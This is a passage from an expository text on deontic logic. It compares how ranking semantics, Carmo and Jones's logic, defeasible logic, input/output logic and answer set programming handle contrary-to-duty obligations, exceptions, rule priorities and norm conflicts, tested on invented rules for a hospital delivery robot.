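Some duties should carry over, though, and the rules alone don't determine which. Suppose the cycle jams and can't be switched off. Two combinations remain, "in, on" and "out, on", and they tie. The robot is therefore no longer obliged to stay out, although the jam has nothing to do with the reasons for R1. The hospital presumably wants "out, on" to rank higher, but none of the three rules requires this. In *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators*, Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues compute a ranking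 from a list of explicit permissions. One state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every listed permission that the other satisfies. Applying this method to the robot's three rules would make the two combinations incomparable instead of tied, and the duty to stay out would still lapse. Prakken and Sergot tried to formulate a general principle for carrying over unrelated duties, but found that their first system allowed undesirable inferences. They later concluded that the usual ways of extending ranking semantics can't supply what is missing.

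Ranking also makes O(e|e) true, because the best worlds with the robot in the room all have the robot in the room. As advice, "given that the robot is in, it ought to be in" is absurd. Prakken and Sergot read the condition as a context, meaning what an agent treats as settled when deciding what to do. Smith may treat the killing as settled and ask only how to do it, but the maker of the rule against killing need not accept that, and the killing remains forbidden. A checker that lists everything obligatory given *e* would need to filter out O(e|e), or it would report the breach of R1 as a duty.

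### Choosing between the two detachments

Ranking semantics avoids Chisholm's contradiction by keeping deontic detachment and giving up factual detachment. If the best worlds have the robot out, and the best worlds with the robot out have the cycle off, then the best worlds have the cycle off. But O(c|e) and the fact *e* imply nothing about the best worlds overall, because the actual world is not one of them. If the robot is in the isolation room and someone asks the checker what ought to be the case, without giving a condition, it returns that the cycle ought to be off.

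The logician Job van Eck described the resulting difficulty in 1982 as the dilemma of commitment and detachment. We can't take a conditional obligation seriously if it never leads to an unconditional one, so factual detachment should be possible. But if it is always possible, two conditional rules with opposite conclusions become inconsistent whenever both their conditions are true, even though they need not be.

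Keeping factual detachment and giving up deontic detachment has its own problems. One proposal reads "if" as "if it were the case that". The robot rules are then consistent and independent, and they yield O c once the robot is in. But O¬e and O c still combine, which produces the pragmatic oddity. Judith DeCew objected that the detachment comes too early. If I am going to break my promise but could still keep it, I ought to keep it, and a duty to apologize doesn't yet follow. The duty can be detached only once the condition is settled.

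Daniel Bonevac proposed in 1998 that both detachments hold by default and that factual detachment wins when they conflict. Once the robot is in, the checker would conclude O c and withhold O¬c. Others go further and block the primary duty, here R1, whenever a contrary-to-duty rule applies. Prakken and Sergot reject this with an example about holiday cottages. There must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The owner of a fenced cottage by the sea has broken no rule, because the permission makes an exception. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed the color rule but still owes any fine for having a fence. A program that treats the two cases alike can't determine which owner owes the fine. Similarly, a doctor's order makes an exception to R1, but a robot that enters without one has still violated R1 even if it runs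 the cycle.

### Adding times and actions

Another way to keep both detachments is to specify when each duty is in force. Suppose the robot is in the corridor at 10:40 and enters the isolation room at 10:42. At 10:40 it can still stay out, so deontic detachment applies, and the robot ought to leave the cycle off. From 10:42 the entry is settled, so factual detachment applies, and the robot ought to run the cycle. The two duties are never in force at the same time. The pragmatic oddity also disappears, because once the robot has entered, it no longer has a duty not to enter at 10:42. A checker can still report the breach by comparing the duty at 10:40 with what happened at 10:42.

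Indexing duties by time doesn't resolve the gentle murder paradox, because the killing and the gentleness occur together. It also fails for another of Prakken and Sergot's cottage examples. There ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there ought to be one. There is a dog. These duties are all in force at once and concern the same moment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the approach as otherwise attractive, but proves that the time-indexed version of this example is inconsistent. Because the dog's presence is already settled, factual detachment yields a duty to have a sign, while deontic detachment yields a duty not to have one.

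Whether the robot's case resembles the dog's depends on how the encoder wrote R1. If *e* means "the robot enters at 10:42", adding times solves the problem. If *e* means "the robot is in the isolation room", as it has so far, the rules at 10:43 have the same form as the cottage rules, and the contradiction returns. The first meaning is probably also better for hygiene, because a robot that leaves at 10:44 should presumably finish disinfecting itself in the corridor. If R2 concerns only where the robot is now, the robot would have to stop the cycle at the door.

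Programmers may prefer to attach duties to actions. In a logic that Meyer published in 1988, an action is forbidden if performing it leads to a state marked as a violation. R3 becomes "after entering, it is obligatory to run the cycle", and the rules are consistent. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that R3 is redundant here too, because any sequence of actions that begins with a forbidden action is itself forbidden. After a forbidden entry, every further action is forbidden, including both running the cycle and not running it. R1 thus implies both R3 and the opposite of R3. If we add an axiom that rules out contradictory duties, then no possible action is forbidden, as Albert Anglberger pointed out in 2008. Like Anderson's *s*, the single violation mark seems too crude for contrary-to-duty rules, because it can't distinguish a robot that has entered and disinfected itself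 from one that has entered and done nothing.

### Carmo and Jones's logic

José Carmo and Andrew Jones write contrary-to-duty rules as conditional obligations and derive two kinds of unconditional obligation from them. *Actual* obligations depend on what is fixed given, among other things, what the agents have decided to do, while *ideal* obligations depend on what would be fixed even if they had decided otherwise. Factual detachment holds with restrictions. Given O(c|e), the robot actually ought to run the cycle if *e* is fixed and the robot can still either run the cycle or leave it off.

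Suppose the robot has gone in but could have decided not to. It actually ought to run the cycle, and ideally it ought to be out with the cycle off. These obligations have different operators, so they don't contradict each other or combine into the pragmatic oddity. Carmo and Jones proposed a list of requirements for any solution, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their logic meets all of them. Besides consistency and independence, they require that both conditional rules have the same logical form, that the logic can express that a violation has occurred, and that it works for cases without times or actions, such as the dog.

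The encyclopedia's main objection is that an agent shouldn't be able to escape a duty merely by deciding to violate it. Suppose that at 10:40 the robot's route planner settles on a path through the isolation room. Given that decision, the entry is fixed, so the robot actually ought to run the cycle and has no actual obligation to stay out, even though it is still in the corridor and could take another route. This would be a serious loophole for a robot, because R1 would stop guiding it as soon as its planner chose to break R1.

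The logic also had a mathematical fault, a conflict between some of its conditions on obligations. Carmo and Jones interpret O(B|A) with a function that takes a context, which is a set of possible worlds, and returns the propositions that are obligatory in it. The conditions on this function seem harmless individually. For example, nothing impossible is obligatory, and a duty in a broad context remains a duty in any narrower context where it can still be fulfilled. The mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen published a paper on the conflict in 2017, and Carmo and Jones published a revised logic in 2022.

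Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, proves that under four of the conditions in the original 1997 system, everything still possible becomes obligatory once an agent has violated a duty. For the robot, the derivation resembles Ross's paradox. If the robot ought to be out, the conditions imply that it ought to be out or playing music. This duty still holds after the robot enters, because the robot can still fulfill it, but now only by playing music. The robot therefore ought to play music, and the same steps imply that it ought not to.

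Kjos-Hanssen finds a milder problem in the 2022 revision. Suppose a student can get an A, B, C or D. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and given that it is C or D, it ought to be C. The conditions allow us to merge these into a single duty that, given any of the four grades, the grade ought to be A or C. Now suppose an A is no longer possible. The merged duty still applies because a C would fulfill it, so the student ought to get a C even though a B is available.

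The invented rules lead to the same problem if we replace the four grades with "out, off", "out, on", "in, on" and "in, off". R2 requires the cycle to be off if the robot is out, and R3 requires it to be on if the robot is in. Merged, they require either "out, off" or "in, on". If the cycle jams on, only "in, on" can fulfill the merged duty, so the robot ought to be in the isolation room. But R1 requires it to be out, so the jam creates a conflict that the rules were never intended to produce.

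Kjos-Hanssen also classifies every finite model of the full 1997 system. In one kind of model, nothing is ever obligatory. In another, only what is already true throughout a context is obligatory in it. The remaining models contain a single forbidden world, and the only real duty is to avoid it. R1 forbids two of the robot's four combinations, "in, on" and "in, off", so the 1997 system cannot express this rule.

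Kjos-Hanssen verified all of these results in the proof assistant Lean, which leaves very little doubt that they follow from the conditions as he entered them. The verification can't show which conditions a logic of duty should have, and people still have to find the examples in which plausible conditions lead to absurd duties. Finding them can take a long time, as the 2017 paper appeared twenty years after the original system.

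### Rules and judgments

Ciabattoni and colleagues consider ranking semantics adequate for contrary-to-duty norms, and they illustrate their own version with robotic agents. Won disagrees, arguing that a consistent version of Chisholm's four statements can still misdescribe Jones's predicament. On the most natural reading, Jones has violated his duty to go, he ought not to tell his neighbors that he is coming, and he faces no difficult choice. A logic should yield all three results, and Won argues that ranking semantics yields at most two.

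Her argument depends on whether the actual world must be one of the best worlds. If it need not be, the logic can express that Jones ought to go and doesn't, but it can't derive that he ought not to tell his neighbors he is coming. If it must be, the logic can derive this, but then whatever ought to be the case is the case, and nobody ever violates a duty. If a version of the logic yielded both the duty to go and the duty not to tell, Jones would fulfill both in the best worlds by going to help without telling anyone, although ideally he should go and tell them.

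Won's solution is to separate two uses of "ought". A normative rule is a standing requirement, such as R1. A normative judgment identifies the best option still available, given the rules and the facts. For the robot, R1, R2 and R3 determine the ranking. Because the robot is in, the two combinations in which it is out are no longer available. The better of the remaining two is "in, on", so the judgment is that the cycle ought to be running. R1 is still a rule, and the robot has violated it. A rule and a judgment do not combine into one duty, so the pragmatic oddity doesn't arise.

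The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's objection to Carmo and Jones, that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings in English, could also be raised here. Won leaves open how listeners tell the two uses apart. This hardly matters for a checker, since the rules are in one file and the program writes its judgments in another. Deciding which facts to treat as settled is harder. If the robot can still leave the isolation room, "out, off" is still available for the next minute, and the best judgment may be that it should leave. The designer has to decide this for each rule, whichever of the logics above they use.

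Won's criticism also has less force when the checker's queries are well chosen. Ranking semantics correctly gives *c* as obligatory given *e*, and the wrong answer comes from a query with no condition. A checker could therefore compare the facts with O¬e to find the breach, then use the settled facts as the condition to find the new duty.

### A test for specification languages

Before writing a real rule book in some formal language, a hospital can try the language on R1, R2 and R3. The rules must be consistent with each of the robot's four combinations. None may be redundant. To check this, the hospital can replace one rule at a time with its opposite, for example "If you enter the isolation room, do not run the disinfection cycle", and see whether the checker's results change. If the robot's position is treated as settled, the checker should report the following.

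| Robot | Cycle | Breaches | What the cycle ought to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| out | off | none | off |
| out | on | R2 | off |
| in | on | R1 | on |
| in | off | R1 and R3 | on |

The checker should not report a duty to play music in any of the four cases, nor a combined duty to be out with the cycle running. When the robot is in, the checker needs to report both the breach of R1 and the duty to run the cycle. If it reports only the breach, nobody learns that the robot still has to disinfect itself. If it reports only the duty, a robot that enters without permission and then disinfects itself has a clean record, although no rule provides that the cycle makes up for the entry.

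## Exceptions and priorities between rules

When a doctor orders the robot into the isolation room, R4 permits what R1 forbids. A nurse would readily treat R4 as an exception to R1, but in SDL the two rules contradict each other.

Rewriting R1 as "If no doctor has ordered you in, do not enter" works only until the hospital adds another exception. Suppose it decides that the robot must stay out while the room's fire alarm is sounding, even if a doctor has ordered it in. R1 and R4 then each need a second condition. The encoder has to revisit the old rules whenever a new one is added, and in a long statute it is hard to know which ones to change. The rewritten R1 also yields a duty only if the checker can prove that no doctor gave an order, and hospital logs rarely record the absence of an order.

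Classical logic forces this rewriting because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows after we add more. Defeasible reasoning gives up this property. Van der Torre's *Reasoning about Obligations* (1997) uses a standard example in which we infer that a bird can fly, then withdraw the conclusion when we learn that the bird is a penguin. Piazza and Sabatini's *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (2025) takes a case about norms from Plato's *Republic*, in which people ought to return what they have borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. We can leave the rule about borrowing as it is and withdraw only the conclusion that the weapon ought to be returned.

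### Facts, rules and defeaters

The logician Donald Nute developed defeasible logic and edited the 1997 collection *Defeasible Deontic Logic*. The version described here comes mainly from *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012). A specification in this logic, called a theory, consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation.

The facts describe the case, for example that a doctor has given an order. Rules come in three kinds. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions, which suits definitions such as "being at the bedside counts as being in the room". The conclusion of a defeasible rule (⇒) stands unless an applicable contrary rule defeats it. A defeater (⇝) can block a contrary conclusion but can't establish one of its own. The superiority relation (>) lists which of two opposed rules prevails.

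Formalizing an exception can require a definition that links it to the general rule. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic code that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. A program can't connect the permission to the prohibition until somebody adds the rule that turning right counts as proceeding.

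A letter on the arrow shows what kind of norm a rule states. With *d* for "a doctor has ordered the robot in", the two rules are

R1: ⇒O ¬e  (always: it is obligatory to be out)

R4: d ⇒P e  (given an order: it is permitted to be in)

R4 > R1.

R4 states a strong permission, one that makes an exception to a prohibition. Writing it as an obligation rule would also oppose R1, but it would misstate the permission. Governatori and colleagues illustrate the problem with a road sign that permits U-turns at a traffic light. If the sign is encoded as an obligation that prevails over the general ban, every driver at that light must make a U-turn. If neither rule is given priority, the program derives neither a duty to turn nor a prohibition on turning. The U-turn is then only weakly permitted, meaning that no prohibition against it can be proved.

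A defeater, d ⇝ e, comes closer to a permission because it removes the prohibition on entering without creating a duty to enter. Governatori and colleagues find little difference between a defeater and a permissive rule when each names a single permission. But a permissive rule can also list several permissions in order of preference, so that if a prohibition blocks one, the next takes effect.

### Proving that the robot must stay out

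A program may conclude that *q* is obligatory if "*q* is obligatory" is already among the facts. Otherwise all of the following must hold.

1. The facts do not include that ¬q is obligatory, that ¬q is permitted, or that *q* is not obligatory.
2. At least one obligation rule for *q* is applicable, which means that its conditions hold.
3. Every rule for ¬q is either inapplicable or defeated. If it is an obligation rule, any applicable rule for *q* that is superior to it defeats it. If it is a permissive rule or a defeater, only a superior, applicable *obligation* rule for *q* defeats it.

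The conditions for a strong permission are similar. Some permissive rule for *q* must be applicable, and every obligation rule for ¬*q* must be inapplicable or defeated. Permissive rules for ¬*q* don't conflict with the permission, because a hospital can permit the robot both to enter and to stay out.

Suppose first that no doctor has given an order. The program checks whether the robot is obliged to be out, so *q* is ¬e.

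1. No fact states an obligation or permission concerning *e*, so the duty has to come from the rules.
2. R1 has no conditions, so it is applicable.
3. R4 is the only rule for *e*. Its condition, *d*, is not among the facts, so R4 is inapplicable.
4. Therefore O¬e. The robot must stay out.

Now add the fact *d* and change nothing else.

1. Again, no fact states an obligation or permission concerning *e*.
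2. R1 is still applicable.
3. R4 is now applicable too, and it opposes R1.
4. Only a superior obligation rule for ¬e could defeat R4. R1 is the only obligation rule for ¬e, and it is not superior to R4.
5. Therefore the program cannot derive O¬e.
6. For the permission, R4 is an applicable permissive rule for *e*.
7. R1 is the only obligation rule against it, and R4 is superior to R1.
8. Therefore P e. The robot may enter.

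To handle the fire alarm, the encoder now adds one rule, f ⇒O ¬e, where *f* means "the fire alarm is sounding", and declares it superior to R4. If a doctor orders the robot in while the alarm is sounding, R4 is applicable, but the fire rule defeats it because it is a superior obligation rule, so O¬e follows again. R1 and R4 stay as originally written.

Without the priority R4 > R1, the order would still lift the prohibition at step 4, because R1 still wouldn't be superior to R4. Step 7 would fail, however, and the program could report only that it can't prove a prohibition, not that the rules permit the entry. An investigator would want to know which is the case.

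The program also does not apply a rule when a fact the rule requires is missing. If the doctor gave the order by telephone and nobody logged it, *d* is not among the facts, and the checker will report a breach of R1. Whoever claims the exception therefore has to prove it. A hospital probably wants this, but it makes the robot's record depend on how carefully people log orders.

### Exceptions and violations

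A robot that enters on a doctor's order falls under an exception to R1, while one that enters without an order violates R1. Van der Torre and Tan (1995) distinguish these as two kinds of defeasibility in *Cancelling and overshadowing*. Another rule can *cancel* an obligation, while a violation only *overshadows* it. An overshadowed obligation no longer guides the agent's next action, but it remains in force, and the agent is still answerable for violating it.

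This problem doesn't arise with penguins, because a penguin that stays on the ground hasn't violated the generalization that birds fly. Methods designed for generalizations therefore don't have to distinguish exceptions from violations, and they can go wrong when applied to norms. The errors usually come from specificity, the principle that a rule for a narrower class of cases prevails over a general one, although it gives the right answer for penguins and for R4.

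In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, Van der Torre and Tan (2013) use a variant of Prakken and Sergot's cottage rules to show the danger of a program that always prefers the more specific rule. Under the original rules, there should be no fence, and if there is one, it should be white. The variant adds that a cottage next to a cliff should have a white fence. Both conditional rules are more specific than the ban, and a white fence conflicts with having no fence, so such a program would let either rule cancel the ban. But only the cliff rule makes an exception, so the program would wrongly exempt an inland owner from the penalty for having a fence if the fence was white.

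The program makes the same mistake with R1 and R3. Suppose it treats two rules as conflicting if the robot could not satisfy both in the cases where the narrower rule applies.

1. R1 applies always, and R3 applies only if the robot is in the isolation room. R3 is therefore more specific.
2. Whenever R3 applies, the robot is in the room, so it can't satisfy R1. The program reports a conflict.
3. The more specific rule prevails, so R3 cancels R1.
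4. The robot has broken no rule by entering.

By this reasoning, a rule book could never attach a consequence to a violation without permitting the violation, because any rule that begins "If you have broken R1" is more specific than R1 and applies only when it is too late to satisfy R1.

*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) gives a definition that a program can use as a test before it applies specificity. A rule is contrary-to-duty relative to another if its condition is inconsistent with what the other requires. R3's condition is that the robot is in, and R1 requires it to be out, so R3 is a contrary-to-duty rule and must not cancel R1. R4's condition is that a doctor has given an order, which is consistent with the robot staying out, so R4 may be an exception. The test also classifies the fence rules correctly, since a cottage can stand next to a cliff without a fence.

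The definition doesn't settle every case. Suppose the hospital adds "If you are in the isolation room and a doctor tells you to stay, you may stay". The condition includes being in the room, so the test classifies the rule as contrary-to-duty and leaves R1 in force. But the hospital may well have meant it as an exception from that moment on, so somebody has to ask the hospital which it intended.

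When the rules leave doubt, van der Torre and Tan propose a default: conduct contrary to an obligation is a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides it. They argue from legal practice, where criminals should have as few chances as possible to pass off a crime as an exception. The same default seems right for a robot, particularly if the robot's own software classifies its conduct as a violation or an exception.

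Their semantics builds in the distinction by ranking possible worlds twice, once from ideal to bad and once from normal to exceptional, an idea from *DefDiode* (Tan and van der Torre, 1995). The cliff rule conflicts with the existing preference for having no fence, so the logic moves cliffside worlds to a more exceptional level, where a white fence is best. The rule about white fences only compares fences with one another, so it conflicts with nothing and creates no exceptional level. A fence away from the cliff therefore remains an ordinary violation. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) also combines the two rankings and disregards abnormal worlds when assessing whether an obligation holds. Van der Torre and Tan's update semantics leaves out permissions, so someone encoding the rules would have to turn R4 into a duty to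 obey the doctor.

A cancelled duty also differs from an outweighed one. Van der Torre and Tan hold that a promise broken to prevent a disaster still counts for something, whereas the ban on fences doesn't apply at the cliff. A checker that treats an outweighed duty as cancelled would miss whatever the agent still owes, such as an explanation to the person who relied on the promise.

For the invented rules, a checker that handles exceptions and violations correctly should give these results.

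| Doctor's order | Robot | Is R1 in force? | Has the robot broken R1? | What the cycle ought to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | out | yes | no | off |
| no | in | yes | yes | on |
| yes | out | no | no | off |
| yes | in | no | no | on |

Defeasible deontic logic produces all four rows if the encoder writes R2 as ¬e ⇒O ¬c and R3 as e ⇒O c. R3 opposes only rules that forbid running the cycle, so it does not conflict with R1, and no priority between them is needed. The mistake can recur if someone generates the superiority relation automatically from specificity and treats R1 and R3 as opposed.

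A more compact notation fails on the last row. Governatori and colleagues write ⇒O a ⊗ b for "*a* is obligatory, and if that obligation is violated, *b* is obligatory". In their example, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, failing that must pay 5% interest, and failing that must pay 10%. If each step is a separate rule, a customer who ends up paying the 10% has violated two of them. If the steps form one chain, she counts as compliant, though to a lower degree than if she had paid on time, and they think this matches the legal view.

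Combining R1 and R3 into the chain ⇒O ¬e ⊗ c would misrepresent them, because the second link takes effect only after a violation of the first. If a doctor has ordered the robot in, R1 is not in force, so there is no violation and the duty to disinfect never arises. The robot would then leave the isolation room contaminated. The chain would also treat disinfection as making up for an unauthorized entry, though no rule provides for this.

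### Other ways to encode exceptions

Logicians have built several other systems for rules with exceptions. They differ mainly in what they make easy to express and what the person encoding the rules has to add.

Many of them start from Raymond Reiter's default logic. A default has the form "if *B* is proved and nothing proved contradicts *C*, conclude *D*". R1 becomes "conclude that the robot ought to be out, provided that nothing shows that a doctor has ordered it in". Conflicting defaults can produce several acceptable sets of conclusions, called extensions. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park that forbids vehicles to enter but requires entry in an emergency, with no priority between the two rules. Their logic derives neither a duty for an ambulance to enter nor a duty for it to stay out. Default logic would typically give one extension in which the ambulance must enter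 and another in which it must not.

The philosopher John Horty treats defaults as reasons. A doctor's order is a reason for one conclusion, the room being infectious is a reason for another, and a stronger reason defeats a weaker one. This suits a checker that has to explain its verdicts, because it can list the competing reasons and the one that prevailed. Horty also lets further defaults determine how strong a reason is, so people can argue about priorities inside the logic. He earlier used a special logic for defeasible "ought" statements. *Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning* (1997) recommends instead adding ordinary deontic principles to an existing system such as Reiter's, which would let an encoder reuse a general theory of defaults.

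Input/output logic represents a norm as a pair of a condition and a requirement, and keeps the norms separate from the facts. Its unconstrained form is monotonic and returns everything the norms require in a given situation. The constrained form first sets aside norms whose requirements can't be met together with the facts. If the robot is in the isolation room without an order, the unconstrained output includes the duty to be out, while the constrained output drops that duty and keeps the duty to run the cycle. A checker can find the breach by comparing the unconstrained output with the facts, then use the constrained output to advise the robot. Exceptions need additional definitions, and Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) investigate how to define weak and strong permission, and obligations with exceptions, across the whole family of these logics. Piazza and Sabatini judge that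 input/output logics still lack well-developed proof systems, which is a drawback for anyone who needs a record of why a duty holds.

Agata Ciabattoni and Björn Lellmann take a proof-based approach using sequents, which are statements that certain premises lead to certain conclusions. They settle conflicts between conditional norms by specificity and a stated superiority relation, so the encoder doesn't have to list a priority for each obvious special case. However, the warning about R3 applies here, so the definition of conflict deserves careful checking before anyone adds contrary-to-duty rules.

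Piazza and Sabatini also use sequents, but they attach two sets of formulas to each line, one for what the premises must entail and one for what they must not. In their example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing verses of scripture), unless it is nighttime. "It is nighttime" goes into the second set, and a reader can check whether the line is sound from that line alone. The drawback is that the exception is part of the rule's own annotation, so in this example adding an exception means editing the old rule. They also accept a conclusion if it holds in at least one extension, arguing that a more cautious policy would exclude too many workable obligations. This is reasonable for an agent choosing a plan, but a checker that reports "the robot was obliged to enter" on this basis could report the opposite with equal justification.

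In answer set programming, a program describes a search problem, and a solver lists the combinations of facts that satisfy it, called answer sets. "Not *p*" can mean that the program fails to derive *p*, which is convenient for writing "unless" conditions. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) encodes an obligation as a constraint that rejects every answer set in which the required proposition doesn't hold. Such a constraint would make violations impossible, so the paper adds a condition under which the program drops the constraint.

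They use this device for two different cases. In the first, a diner ought not to eat with his fingers, but he must if he has asparagus, so having asparagus switches off the general rule. In the second, Chisholm's Jones ought to go and help his neighbors, and his not going switches off that duty. For the robot, R1 would disappear both when a doctor had ordered the entry and when the robot had entered without an order. The solver correctly finds in both cases that the cycle must be running, but it records no breach in either, which is wrong for the unauthorized entry.

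Gupta and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no special proposition for "a violation has occurred", and they remark that a person would also drop a violated obligation. People do stop trying to keep a promise they have already broken, but they don't usually conclude that they never owed anything. To record the violation, the encoder only has to add a rule that derives "R1 violated" whenever the robot is in and no doctor has ordered it in. This brings back a version of Anderson's violation proposition, with a separate one for each rule. With that addition, answer set programming is a good choice when the hospital wants to see every acceptable outcome at once, for example while planning the robot's rounds.

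### Where priorities come from

Governatori and colleagues place no restriction on the superiority relation. It is a list of pairs of rules, and the reason for listing a pair has no effect in the logic. Lawyers traditionally use three principles to decide which of two conflicting rules prevails: the more specific rule over the more general, the later over the earlier, and the rule from the higher authority over the rule from the lower.

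A program can often determine which of two rules is more specific by checking whether one rule's condition implies the other's. If neither does, specificity can't settle which rule takes priority. For example, "the patient is a child" and "the patient is on the surgical ward" can both be true, but neither implies the other. Applying the other two principles requires each rule's date and author, which encoders leave out of the file if they copy only the rule's text.

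The principles can also conflict. Suppose the ward sister wrote R4 in January, and the hospital board issued R1 in March after an outbreak. R4 is more specific, but R1 is later and comes from a higher authority. If an encoder applies all three principles and enters every result, the list contains both R4 > R1 and R1 > R4. When a doctor then gives an order, R1 is a superior obligation rule under the conditions for obligation and defeats R4, so the robot must stay out. Under the conditions for permission, R4 is superior to R1, so the robot may enter. The checker therefore reports the entry as both forbidden and permitted.

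Governatori and colleagues prove that no act comes out as both obligatory and forbidden if the facts do not already contain such a clash and the superiority relation has no cycles, meaning that no chain of priorities leads from a rule back to itself. Under the same conditions, no act comes out as both forbidden and strongly permitted. A program can search for cycles before the robot leaves the pharmacy, but it can't decide which priority to delete to break one.

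One solution is to rank the principles themselves. Legal systems generally put higher authority first, and a traditional maxim holds that a later general law does not displace an earlier special one. If the hospital puts authority first, R1 prevails. The permission in R4 then never has any effect, because R1 always applies and defeats it. The board may have intended this, or it may have forgotten that the ward's rule existed, so an encoder who finds such a permission should ask the board before deleting it.

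Horty's approach allows the hospital to write "board rules outrank ward rules" and "specific rules outrank general ones" into the rule file as defaults. The checker's explanation then includes the argument about R1 and R4, which otherwise only the encoder would know. These defaults can also conflict, and ranking them takes another rule. Eventually the hospital has to choose an order or leave a conflict unresolved. Recording the principle behind each priority also helps, because a priority based on a rule's January date needs review when the ward reissues that rule in June.

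## Finding conflicts between rules and deciding what to do with them

At 10:00 a nurse in the isolation room requests medicine, and no doctor has ordered the robot to enter. R5 requires the robot to deliver the packet by 10:10. R1 forbids it to enter, and the room has no hatch, so the robot must break one of the two rules. This is a norm conflict: the agent cannot satisfy all the obligations that apply to it. Unlike in Chisholm's paradox, the problem arises without an earlier violation. A superiority relation between R1 and R5 would resolve the conflict, but nobody at the invented hospital has ranked them.

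### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Let *p* stand for "the robot delivers the packet to the isolation room".

1. O¬e. (R1)
2. O p. (R5, once the request has come in.)
3. O e. (From line 2, because the robot can't deliver to the room without entering it.)

Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other under axiom D. If an encoder drops D, they no longer do, but the rest of SDL still combines them into one duty, and the derivation continues.

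4. O(e and ¬e). (From lines 1 and 3, by combining them.)
5. O x, for any x. (From line 4, because a contradiction implies every statement.)

Logicians call this result deontic explosion, and Chisholm's paradox also leads to it once D is dropped. A contradiction under D would make the checker wrong about both facts and duties, while deontic explosion makes it wrong only about duties. That is still a serious problem for the hospital, which wants the checker to check duties.

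### Containing the conflict

The most direct repair is to block line 4. The robot then has a duty to enter and a duty to stay out, but no duty to do both. K must be dropped too, because it also combines two obligations into a new one. A program may still draw the consequences of a single duty, which is how line 3 follows from line 2. A serious drawback is that the checker could no longer derive the duty to leave the disinfection cycle off, even on a day without any conflict, because that duty follows only from R1 and R2 together.

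A method associated with the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and John Horty combines duties as far as they are compatible. The program forms every maximal consistent subset of the duties, meaning a set that the robot could satisfy in full, but not if any other duty were added. Suppose that room 12 has also requested medicine and the robot has time for both trips. If we leave R2 and R3 aside, there are two such sets. Both contain the duty to serve room 12, but one also contains the duty to stay out of the isolation room, and the other contains the duty to serve it.

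The designer can count something as obligatory if at least one set implies it, or only if every set does. Neither reading leads to explosion, because each set is consistent. Both make the delivery to room 12 obligatory, but they differ over the isolation room.

| What the robot does | Breaches if some set is enough | Breaches if all sets must agree |
|---|---|---|
| stays out | the duty to deliver | none |
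| enters and delivers | the duty to stay out | none |
| enters without delivering | both duties | the duty to stay out or deliver |

The last entry follows because one set implies "the robot stays out" and the other implies "the robot delivers", so both imply that it does one or the other. The "all" reading is attractive for planning because it leaves the robot a choice and still rules out a pointless entry. It makes a poor record, though, because it wouldn't show that a patient went without medicine. The "some" reading would show that, but under it the robot commits a breach whatever it does, so the hospital shouldn't use the number of breaches to judge how well the robot chose.

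The results also depend on how the hospital divides its rules. If it had written "stay out of the isolation room and serve room 12" as one instruction, the program would have to keep or drop both parts together. On the "all" reading, the program would then drop the duty to serve room 12, although nothing conflicts with it.

A program can also assign a penalty to each violation and look for the outcome with the smallest penalty. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) does this in answer set programming. An ordinary constraint excludes any outcome that violates it, while a weak constraint only adds a penalty. Each weak constraint has a level and a weight. The solver first minimizes the total weight of violations on the highest level, then on the next level down, so no number of violations on a lower level can outweigh one on a higher level.

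In one of their examples, a woman has a duty to meet a friend for dinner, but her child has an emergency. They place the duty to help the child on a higher level, and the solver returns a single answer set, in which she ought to help the child. The duty to meet the friend is missing from it because the encoding excludes any outcome in which the agent fails to do something obligatory. Only the penalty on the lower level shows that she has let her friend down, so a checker based on this encoding has to report the penalties along with the obligations.

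If the hospital puts R1 on a higher level than R5, the robot stays out however many packets are waiting. If it puts both on the same level, with weight 3 for entering and weight 1 for each missed delivery, the robot stays out when the isolation room has requested two packets. With three the outcomes tie, and with four the robot goes in. A hospital may want such trade-offs for minor rules, but a board that thought it had closed the isolation room would be surprised to find the robot entering to deliver four packets.

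Levels can also create priorities that nobody chose. Hatschka and colleagues assign levels from a list of comparisons between obligations. Their program gives the lowest level to obligations that outrank nothing, sets them aside, and repeats the step one level higher with the rest. Suppose the hospital has said only that R1 matters more than R2. R2 and R5 then share the lower level, and R1 goes above both. The robot will therefore let the patient wait, although nobody compared R1 with R5. An encoder should list each pair that the method ranked without instructions and ask the hospital about it.

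### Whether genuine dilemmas exist

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can face a genuine moral dilemma, in which two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other. Those who believe in dilemmas usually point to cases such as Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who could either join the fight against the Germans or stay with his mother, who had no other comfort left. They add that people who have had to break a serious duty feel guilty, and that their guilt seems appropriate, which would be strange if they had done everything they ought to. Opponents reply that regret is appropriate but guilt isn't, or that one duty did outweigh the other and the person couldn't tell which.

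A well-known argument against dilemmas has two premises. The first, which is the principle behind line 4 above, is that if I ought to do A and ought to do B, I ought to do both. The second is that "ought" implies "can", meaning that I can do whatever I ought to do. It follows that if I ought to do A and ought to do B, I can do both, so they don't conflict. Anyone who accepts dilemmas must therefore reject at least one of the premises.

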